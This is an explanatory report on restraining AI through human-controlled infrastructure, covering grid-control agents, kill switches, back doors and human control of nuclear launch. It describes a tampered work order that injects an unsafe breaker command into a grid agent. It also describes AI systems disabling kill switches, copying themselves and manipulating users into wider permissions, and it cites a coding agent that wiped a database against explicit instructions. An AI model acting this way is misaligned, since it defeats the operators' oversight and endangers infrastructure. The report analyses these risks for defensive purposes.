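# Limiting advanced AI through human-built infrastructure: authority over weapons, failsafes that need people, and deliberate back doors

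## Why an AI system depends on infrastructure that people built

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can affect the physical world only through a machine that carries out its commands or a person who acts on its words. Many of those machines belong to infrastructure that people designed and still operate, such as power grids, communication networks, weapons and the data centres in which AI systems run. One group of proposals for limiting advanced AI relies on human control of this infrastructure. People would never give an AI system authority over weapons, would fit dangerous equipment with locks and fallbacks that only people can operate, and would deliberately keep a way to stop an AI system or get back into it.

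Part of the appeal of these limits is that people can use them before anyone understands what goes on inside an AI model. An engineer can unplug a cable, for example, without knowing the model's motives. It is harder to tell whether unplugging the cable is enough, which depends on how software reaches equipment.

### What a model needs in order to run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until somebody loads them into chips, usually specialised processors in a data centre. Those chips need electricity, cooling and a network connection that carries requests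 in and answers out. Cutting the power stops the output, at least from that copy.

The number of copies depends on how the developer distributes the model. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, divide the leading models into proprietary ones, which customers reach through a service the developer manages, and open-weight ones, which customers can run on their own machines. A power company may prefer an open-weight model because its operating data then stays on its own network. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't cut off their access as it could with a service it runs.

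To affect the physical world, a model needs chips and power, and it also needs either a person to act on its output or other software to pass that output to a machine. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The model produces a structured request, the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Engineers call a system that works in this loop an agent. People write the program that connects the request to the operation, so they can add a check there. But the check is optional, and a program that carries out every request immediately, without human review, also fits Anthropic's description.

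### From a line of text to an open breaker

Power grids are a good example because few steps separate a written instruction from a physical change in the equipment. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes an agent that helps a control room and reads work orders, among other things. A work order that someone has tampered with instructs the agent to open a heavily loaded branch to clear a diagnostic code. A branch is a line or transformer joining two points of the grid, and opening it means separating the contacts of the circuit breakers that connect it. The power it carried then shifts to neighbouring branches, which may overload, or part of the grid may lose its connection to the rest.

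The equipment along the way is operational technology, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as programmable systems and devices that "interact with the physical environment". Engineers usually picture it in levels, with field devices at the bottom, controllers and supervisory systems above them, and the company's business network at the top. Language models mostly sit at the top, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that these American and Australian cyber security agencies wrote with partners in five other countries and that NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, joined in releasing in December 2025. So the command has some way to travel. In a typical arrangement it would go like this:

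1. The model, having processed the work order, outputs an "open branch" command with the branch's identifier. This is still only text. A person has already mattered, though, because someone chose to connect the model to a switching tool and could have refused.
2. Ordinary software receives the request and checks that it is well formed. The company can have this program hold every request until an engineer approves it.
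3. In Rafy's design, a further program simulates what the command would do to the grid. If the result breaks a limit, nothing happens and the matter goes to a human operator or to a separately certified controller.
4. The command enters the supervisory system through which operators watch and switch the grid. The company can require an operator to confirm it there.
5. A controller in the substation turns the message into an electrical signal. Technicians can set a selector switch on the equipment to "local", and remote commands then have no effect until somebody drives out and turns it back.
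6. The signal releases a latch in the breaker and the contacts spring apart, typically in less than a tenth of a second. Nobody can step in here. People can only decide afterwards whether to close the breaker again.

Putting a person at any of the first five steps slows the process, and a company would install the agent in large part to save time. CISA and ASD's ACSC nonetheless advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

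The automated check at step 3 deserves a closer look, because it shows what a guard can promise. Write x for the present state of the grid, a for the proposed action and f(x, a) for the state that the simulation predicts. The rule is then

G(x, a) = W(a) · S(f(x, a)),

where W is 1 if the command is well formed and S is 1 if the predicted state is safe; otherwise each is 0. Safe means that the grid stays connected, that no branch carries more than its rating, that generators stay within their range and that any deliberate cuts to customers' supply stay within a budget. The program releases the command only when G equals 1.

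Rafy tested the rule on a simulated grid of 14 nodes and 20 branches. A random generator, not a language model, stood in for an agent under attack. It was set to propose an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time, and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. Checking only the form of the commands let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious wording let through 210. The simulation check let through none, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe. In more informative runs, Rafy gave the check wrong information. With errors of up to 20 per cent in the measured loads, it accepted 5.63 per cent of the unsafe actions. When the true ratings of the branches were 20 per cent below those in its model, it accepted 30.09 per cent.

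### The condition on which the idea rests

Rafy also proves that no released command can take the grid outside the safe limits if three assumptions hold: every request to the equipment passes through the check, the equipment carries out only what the check releases, and the simulation is exactly right about the quantities that matter. The experiments with bad data show what happens when the third assumption fails. The first two assumptions also apply to every lock and switch that people might use to restrain an AI system.

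A chokepoint is a system or decision that an AI must go through to produce some effect, and where people can stop it. Limiting AI through infrastructure can prevent a harm only if every route to that harm passes through a guarded point.

This condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the substation's supplier keeps a remote connection to the controller for maintenance. A command sent over that connection enters at step 5 and bypasses the approvals at steps 2 to 4. Installing AI can itself create such a path. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that integration may add entry points that outsiders can reach over the internet, and that suppliers may not reveal which functions of a product make outside connections. They recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in.

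### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in a decision come from debates about weapons. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person authorises the specific action. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A system with the human out of the loop acts without human authorisation or supervision.

The US Defense Department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012, does not contain the phrase "in the loop". The Arms Control Association, in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, attributes to the department a 2012 definition under which an in-the-loop weapon must "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", but that wording is not in the directive either. The directive's closest category is the "semi-autonomous" weapon, intended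 to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2013) matched this category to "human in the loop", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still does.

The department counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target, even though the missile does the rest. By that standard, an operator who tells an agent to relieve an overloaded power line and lets it choose which breakers to open might count as in the loop. Under the stricter meaning, which this report uses from here on, the operator has to approve each breaker before the agent opens it.

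Being on the loop depends on time. The Department of Defense described supervised weapons as ones whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor watching a breaker has no such chance, and can only repair the result. Nor does American policy demand a human in the loop for weapons in general. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep citing a requirement that does not exist. (The promises that nuclear-armed states have made about launch decisions are a separate matter.)

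### Three ways to use a chokepoint

The simplest limit is to withhold authority. People give the agent no access to the switching tool, and they build the weapon without any connection through which software could fire it. This assumes that the system cannot get the authority another way, such as by stealing a password or persuading someone to grant it, and that people will keep refusing even when refusing puts them at a disadvantage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, doubt both assumptions. They expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider permissions, and they warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. The pressure seems likely to cause problems sooner, because a company that wants work done faster may give its agent more access without being tricked.

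Alternatively, the dangerous function can exist but stay locked until people open it. This lock is one kind of failsafe, a device or rule that puts or keeps a system in a safe state when something goes wrong. A human-only failsafe requires people to perform a physical or secret act that is designed so software cannot do it, such as turning a key or entering a code that no computer stores. The AI system must not be able to imitate the act, learn the secret or deceive the people who hold it. Those people must be within reach, know what they are doing and be willing to refuse. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they would need to operate manually when it fails.

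Designers also have to decide what "safe" means for each piece of equipment, because opening a breaker can either cause an accident or prevent one. When Rafy's check rejects a command, the grid stays as it is, which is fine unless a line is already overheating and needs to be switched off. Protective devices on every grid open breakers automatically for that reason.

The remaining approach is to let the system run but keep a way to stop it or regain access. A kill switch is any means of stopping a running AI system, from ending its processes to cutting its power. A back door is a way into or around a system's normal controls, built in on purpose and reserved for certain parties. In computer security the term often suggests an intruder's secret entrance, and an intruder could also use one built for the owner. This approach assumes that the AI system has not disabled the switch, copied itself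 to machines the switch does not reach, or finished doing the damage. It also needs people to notice the trouble in time, agree to act, and keep everyone else from using the back door. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, the people in charge of a kill switch may delay using it while they argue over whether an incident qualifies.

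### What the AI can do and what it is trying to do

The danger behind all three measures is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Published definitions differ, partly over whether people could still regain control. Somani and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, define it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix and colleagues compare two other definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by a large international panel of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues cite a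 coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers that case, but the expert panel's does not. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation and reserve "loss of control" for harm on the scale of a national emergency, which they put at roughly $1.4 billion and up.

People can try to prevent such outcomes in two ways. One is to shape the system's aims, or more cautiously its tendencies, so that it does not set out to do harm. Developers attempt this in training, for example by having people compare a model's answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Rojas and colleagues regard the result as a layer of behaviour on top of the trusted calculations and checks. They think it improves how the model acts but cannot by itself guarantee that a command respects the limits of the grid.

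The other approach is to limit what the system can do in its deployment, whatever its aims. Stix and colleagues distinguish intrinsic factors, which are a system's capabilities and propensities, from extrinsic ones, which are where people deploy it, what means it has of affecting the world, and what they authorise it to do with them. Chokepoints are entirely extrinsic, since an agent that loses access to the switching tool is as skilled as before. Stix and colleagues favour starting with extrinsic limits because researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities or propensities would lead to loss of control, or at what level, while a company can cut an agent's permissions right away.

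That argument is good, but it makes the two directions look more separate than they are. A skilled enough system may find a way around a limit, and its aims affect whether it looks for one. Still, neither direction can replace the other. The agent with the tampered work order could have been trying its best to clear a fault, with no bad aims. A system with bad aims and no access to any switch can still write a persuasive message to someone who has access.

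## Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people

Governments are closer to agreement on nuclear launch than on any other authority that people might withhold from AI. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have each said, in some form, that people will stay in control of launches. The scope of these promises depends on how a launch works, because a launch is a series of separate actions and software already performs some of them.

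### The American launch chain

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Specialists call the sensors, communication links, people and procedures behind that decision nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article by a retired American general (Shanahan, 2025). An attack by long-range missiles would involve every part of NC3.

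Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors first, and radars would pick up the missiles later in their flight. Software processes these signals and produces a warning without anyone having to act. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that rule-based programs identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Engineers wrote the rules in advance, so the same signal always gives the same answer.

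Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, then judge whether the warning is real. They used to look at separate systems, but a newer tool called Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, so operators can assess threats faster. A person still makes the assessment that goes up the chain of command, but depends on machines for nearly all of the evidence.

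If the threat looks real, staff connect the president to a conference with senior advisers, normally including the secretary of defense and the head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. The advisers describe the attack and the responses planners have already prepared. Officials hope AI will save the most time at this stage. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in November 2024 that he would much rather bring a president options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, as TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former officials. He imagines AI recommending options and working out which targets other weapons have already destroyed.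 The decision would still belong to the president, who can ignore the advisers and needs nobody's consent.

To order a launch, the president reads a code from a card, and an officer at the Pentagon's command centre checks it. The officer is verifying only that the speaker is the president, not whether the order is wise.

The command centre turns the order into a short coded message and sends it to the forces. Major General Ty Neuman of the Air Force's Global Strike Command wants AI to pick the route. He said signals will be going "in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, and a human operator won't be able to tell which path is safest. A program that picks the route can also delay or lose the order. It should not be able to forge one, as long as it has no access to the codes that the crews check orders against.

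Crews in missile control centres, submarines and aircraft check the launch order against their own codes before carrying it out. A launch takes several people acting together, and nobody can call a missile back afterwards.

People have to act at four points: NORAD's assessment, the president's order, the command centre's release of the message and the crew's launch. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer for nuclear matters, told the audience at a 2025 symposium not to worry, because there would always be a human deciding and "that human will be the president". His assurance covers only one of the four points. On the same panel, Neuman said that the human in the loop should really just be there to inform and to make sure that the transmitted data is right. He was mainly discussing communications, where such a limited role may be reasonable, but his remark shows how little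 "in the loop" can mean when an official uses the phrase loosely.

The president's order may also lead to strikes that no person has individually approved. Vaddi describes a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike the targets by themselves. He says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, but that people may see benefits in it in 30 years or so. Chris McGuire, the other former official in the interview, would firmly rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. But he thinks AI will probably make a great many decisions once nuclear weapons are flying, and he excludes only the initial decision.

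Accounts differ on how much AI is already in the chain. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Mishra and Reiner wrote the same month that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. They disagree partly because Mishra and Reiner count rule-based detection as AI. But Shanahan's statement is hard to reconcile with what American commanders were saying by then. STRATCOM told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and spoke of adopting them into the nuclear systems architecture. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review had not mentioned AI directly.

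Shanahan's larger worry, that AI can influence a launch decision without being part of the chain of command, is more convincing. An analyst may use a language model to summarise reports on a foreign army, and that summary may feed a broader assessment that reaches the president's advisers with no sign that AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. That seems a modest request, and disclosure would also help show whether governments keep their promises about "informing" decisions.

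### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

In 2021, a US national commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States make a similar pledge. He recalls that Defense Department colleagues found the idea weird, and that it got into the 2022 nuclear review with little scrutiny because they had more important things to deal with. He says people misstate the pledge as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications), which he calls profoundly wrong because he expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning.

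Other promises followed, and the Arms Control Association has collected their wording. The differences are easier to see side by side.

| Who and when | Central words | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, joint paper, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information and execution |
| US and China, Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
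| US Congress, section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | People take "the ultimate responsibility"; "all relevant weapons systems" are under human control | No particular stage |
| India, statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions of an unstated kind |
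| US, report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution |
| Russia, report to the same conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | No particular stage |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

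Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack, nobody examines the report, and the president orders retaliation. This satisfies Biden and Xi's formula because a person decided, but it fails the 2022 paper's standard because nobody controlled an action that was critical to informing the decision. Now suppose the warning was correct and the president gave a proper order, but software released the missiles without any crew. Biden and Xi's formula still permits this, but Section 1638 does not. Vaddi reads the section's phrase "positive human actions" as also requiring a regional commander to be in the loop if the president had delegated a decision to that commander. However, the principle quoted from Section 1638 covers execution and leaves out the information that the president acts on, and Congress wrote only that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle.

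The word "critical" is also a weak spot in the wider formulas. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, note that no state has fully spelled out which actions count. The American report of May 2026 drops the phrase "all actions critical to" from the country's earlier pledge. On a strict reading, the earlier wording required a person at every critical action, while a single person somewhere in the process could satisfy the new wording. The change may only be an editor's shortening, and the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the commitment has weakened, which is itself a problem.

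France's 2026 report refers back to the joint paper. Britain had made a broader promise in June 2022, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI. Pakistan's sentence praises a principle that other states have adopted and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it, without describing Pakistan's own arrangements. But Pakistan did endorse the 2024 summit document on military AI, which repeats the language of the joint paper. Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position when Su and colleagues surveyed states' positions in October 2025.

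In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it considers human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". In the same document it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, along with phrases such as "forms and degree of human involvement", because international law does not clearly define them. Russia is right that the meaning is unsettled. Su and colleagues find that each country understands human control differently, and that some may equate it with a person merely watching. But Russia has also argued that talks on rules for AI are premature without a common understanding, which states would need talks to reach. Some analysts suspect that Moscow wants to keep its options open for strategic advantage. Its own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgment is no better defined than the phrases it rejects. Sergei Karakaev, the commander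 of its land-based missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully studied, a reason that would no longer apply once the technology improved.

Some states without nuclear weapons dislike the pledge for the opposite reason. An American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 was going to include the sentence on human control, but the final version left it out. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states feared the sentence would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

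### Why nobody can check

Human approval of a launch leaves no visible evidence comparable to a missile silo, which satellites can photograph, or the warheads on a missile, which inspectors can count if a treaty lets them in. A control room where an officer must confirm an order may contain the same equipment as one where a program confirms it, and a software update could replace the officer with the program after inspectors left. Even a complete copy of the software would not show whether the officer used any judgment or pressed the button every time.

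Governments will not hand over their launch software for inspection. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, observe that a state would fear showing its enemy a weakness in its launch system. They think compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, "if not impossible", to verify. States also have not settled what an inspector would look for. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and are not actively discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

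Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless favour a binding treaty, because a state faces worse consequences for cheating once it has made a formal public commitment. They would also have each signatory write the ban into its domestic law. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because a legislature can question only its own country's generals under oath. The US Senate Armed Services Committee took a step in this direction in June 2026. Its draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. The committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier, so AI could still shape much of the information behind a president's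 decision to launch.

### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union came closest to removing people from the decision. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the leaders in Moscow. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a research article on automated nuclear threats, describes how it worked. Once someone activated it, the system monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If not, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

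The rule for the transfer can be written as

T = A · D · (1 − C),

where A is 1 if the system is active, D is 1 if the sensors report a nuclear explosion and C is 1 if the link to the leaders works; otherwise each is 0. Authority passes to the bunker only when T equals 1. With the system active and no nuclear attack under way, a mistaken transfer would therefore take two failures together, a false report of an explosion and a dead link. That is a real safeguard in peacetime. It is weaker in a conventional war, when bombing could cut the link and disturb some of the sensors on the same day.

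Perimeter automated the finding that an attack had taken place and the transfer of launch authority, but left the launch to an officer. By the strict definition there was a human in the loop, since no missiles would launch until that officer acted. But he would have been underground with no superior to ask, and the report of an attack would have come from the same system that had just given him the authority to launch.

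Perimeter is a good test of what the modern promises would allow. Biden and Xi's formula would allow it, because a human decides whether to launch. The American formula fits it badly, because it refers to the president's decisions and Perimeter exists for when no leader is left to make them. In its 2026 report, Russia promises strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leadership, which is also hard to reconcile with a system designed to work after their deaths. Schwartz and Horowitz think that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

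### Should the United States build one?

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States should build an automated system for nuclear retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less and less time to respond to a first strike. Such a strike might destroy the command system before the president could order anything, or force a rushed and bad decision. According to this argument, an automated system would make retaliation certain, and an enemy who knew this would not attack.

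Leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. But this benefit comes from a machine that waits for actual explosions, as Perimeter did. A machine that responds sooner, while missiles are still in flight, has to act on an unconfirmed warning. Arguing for automation because leaders have less time to decide seems to favor this second, more dangerous kind of machine.

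The usual objection to automating the launch decision is that automated systems fail. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly reported an American attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz also point to the flight-control software that caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of market value in minutes before the market recovered. A machine-learning system would have further problems because its reasoning is opaque and there has been no nuclear war for it to learn from. An intruder who got into the system might also start a war or prevent a retaliation.

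McGuire objects that the United States doesn't need an automated launch system. He says it has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders and can be confident that its crews will obey a valid order. In his view, Russia automated because it does not trust its people to use the weapons. Having the president make the first decision takes a few very stressful minutes, and removing the president would add a lot of risk for little gain. Vaddi adds that using nuclear weapons is a political act, which depends on how peoples and governments will respond as well as on which targets a strike destroys. If it only required executing a plan, the United States could have had a computer do it long ago.

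I find the argument from need stronger than the argument from failure, since defenders of a dead hand can always promise better engineering.

The need could grow, however. American retaliation rests largely on submarines that an enemy cannot find, and McGuire himself is "profoundly worried" that AI will make them findable, perhaps within five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think this is close. If McGuire is right, the fear behind the dead-hand proposal becomes more reasonable, but missiles on mobile launchers would address the same weakness and leave the president in charge. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that proposes them as a second line of retaliation.

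### How giving up control can strengthen a threat

A government might automate its launch decision to coerce other states as well as to defend itself through retaliation. When two states can destroy each other, a threat to use nuclear weapons over anything short of survival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

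Leaders have milder ways to commit themselves, such as making threats in public, putting missiles on high alert or delegating launch authority to officers. All of these leave a person who may back out at the last moment, whereas a computer stops only if somebody has programmed it to.

A small calculation shows why even a doubtful claim of automation might work. Let h be the chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, r the chance that an automated system would, and q the chance, as the threatened state sees it, that the system is really switched on. The threatened state then puts the chance of a nuclear strike at

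p = q · r + (1 − q) · h.

If, for illustration, h is 5 per cent, r is 90 per cent and q is only 20 per cent, then p is 22 per cent. The threatened state's estimate of the danger more than quadruples, even though it thinks the system is probably a bluff.

The same formula shows that strengthening the threat conflicts with safety. An override that lets the leader cancel a launch lowers r back towards h, so the threat loses its added force. A government making such a threat would therefore want to be seen giving up the human control that the pledges call for.

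### The experiments on British politicians and voters

No government has made an automated nuclear threat of this kind, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

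In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and in the other, he announces that AI will launch them automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is also on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

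| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each read one version | Each read one version | Each read both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the estimated chance of a strike | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
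| Effect on the expected risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about Putin's own decision. The automated version stated explicitly that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence, and its counterpart about Putin, from the later surveys because a real system might well have an override. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but it was no longer clear whether automation made people more willing to back down.

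The politicians are the more important group, and their answers only partly fit the theory. Automation is supposed to work by making people believe the threat, but the members of Parliament believed both threats equally and were still less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case, or may have expected a retreat to be easier to explain to voters. Either could be true, but both explanations came after the result. The nine-point difference is also only about ten people in a sample of 117.

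The public's answers are puzzling because automation raised the expected chance of a strike by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but by slightly more if NATO did not cross it and the system made a mistake. Taken at face value, this means that backing down reduced the expected risk no more under the automated system than under Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident may itself push a country to give in. That makes sense if giving in gets the system switched off, but the scenario did not promise that.

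Compared with Putin's own threat, automated threats did not significantly increase the public's sense of danger from Russia, its support for military spending or its opposition to nuclear disarmament. Feelings were already so strong in both groups that they could hardly get stronger. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also compares the automated threat with a vague one that never mentions nuclear use. In that comparison, the automated threat increased all three. A government that went from hints to an automated threat could therefore expect some backlash, although much of it may come from the explicit mention of nuclear use.

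Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". In the first sample, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing the line whichever version they had read. The studies cover one country and one crisis, and answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding in cabinet whether to risk losing London. The most generous assumption is that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which puts q close to 1 in the formula above.

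A real government would struggle to convince its rivals that it had handed the launch decision to a machine. Rivals would know that leaders hate to surrender control and that a bluff would bring the benefits without the danger. The government could stage a test, stake its leader's reputation on a public announcement, or let foreign spies find the evidence. But it could not publish its code, and without doing so it could not prove whether a person was in control.

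Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to refuse to automate nuclear launch. They worry about leaders who fear being killed in a first strike, or who are losing a conventional war and have few options left. A promise to keep a human in the loop may do little to restrain such leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz advise other states to threaten sanctions against anyone they catch building an automated launch system. They also advise nuclear-armed states to ensure that their own forces could survive a first strike. A government that is confident it could retaliate has less reason to hand the decision to a machine.

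## When people decide on the basis of what machines tell them

A government can leave the launch decision to its leader and still depend on machines for nearly everything the leader knows when making it. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a meeting of the Pugwash scientists' movement, Lin (2025) asks what "in the loop" means if a president gets information only from AI. One answer is that a person has control in name only if they would have approved whatever the machine recommended. Researchers can test for this by giving people the same evidence with and without a machine's advice and counting how many change their minds.

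### Shaping a decision without making it

An AI system can affect a launch decision by filtering the warnings that reach an officer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. This could spare operators many false alarms, but it could also hide a real missile. An officer is much less likely to question a track that was filtered out than one that appeared on the screen.

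Machines can also mislead decision-makers through written summaries. Language models sometimes produce confident falsehoods, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls confabulations and lists among the main hazards of using AI in nuclear command. Even an accurate summary can mislead. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) imagine an AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official who interprets the movement as possible preparation for something worse. But launchers also move when their owner fears an attack, and the official can't tell which is happening from the detection alone.

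An AI system that drafts or ranks a president's options influences the decision more subtly. Slovic and Lin describe a survey in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could support either continuing the war or launching a nuclear strike on a city, which would end it sooner with no further American deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million. When the researchers later showed people both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent.

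Slovic and Lin attribute the first result to "psychic numbing", the failure of feelings to keep up with the number of victims. The second is more relevant to a list of options, because adding a worse strike made the smaller one look moderate. All the casualty figures were explicit, so better information would not have helped. Human planners, who have written presidents' options for decades, can produce the same effect. But a president can ask a planner why an option is on the list, while the explanation an AI system gives may not be the real reason.

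### The minutes in a missile warning

A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Governments don't publish how they expect to spend that time, but outside estimates often leave an American president about ten minutes to decide, and sometimes much less. The calculation is

D = F − (w + b + e),

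where F is the flight time, w is the time needed to detect and assess the attack, b is the time needed to reach and brief the president, and e is the time needed to send the order and get missiles out of their silos before the enemy's warheads land. Suppose, for illustration, that w and b are 5 minutes each and e is 8. With a 30-minute flight, the president has 12 minutes. With a 15-minute flight, D is minus 3, so the silo missiles cannot get away in time, even if the president decides instantly.

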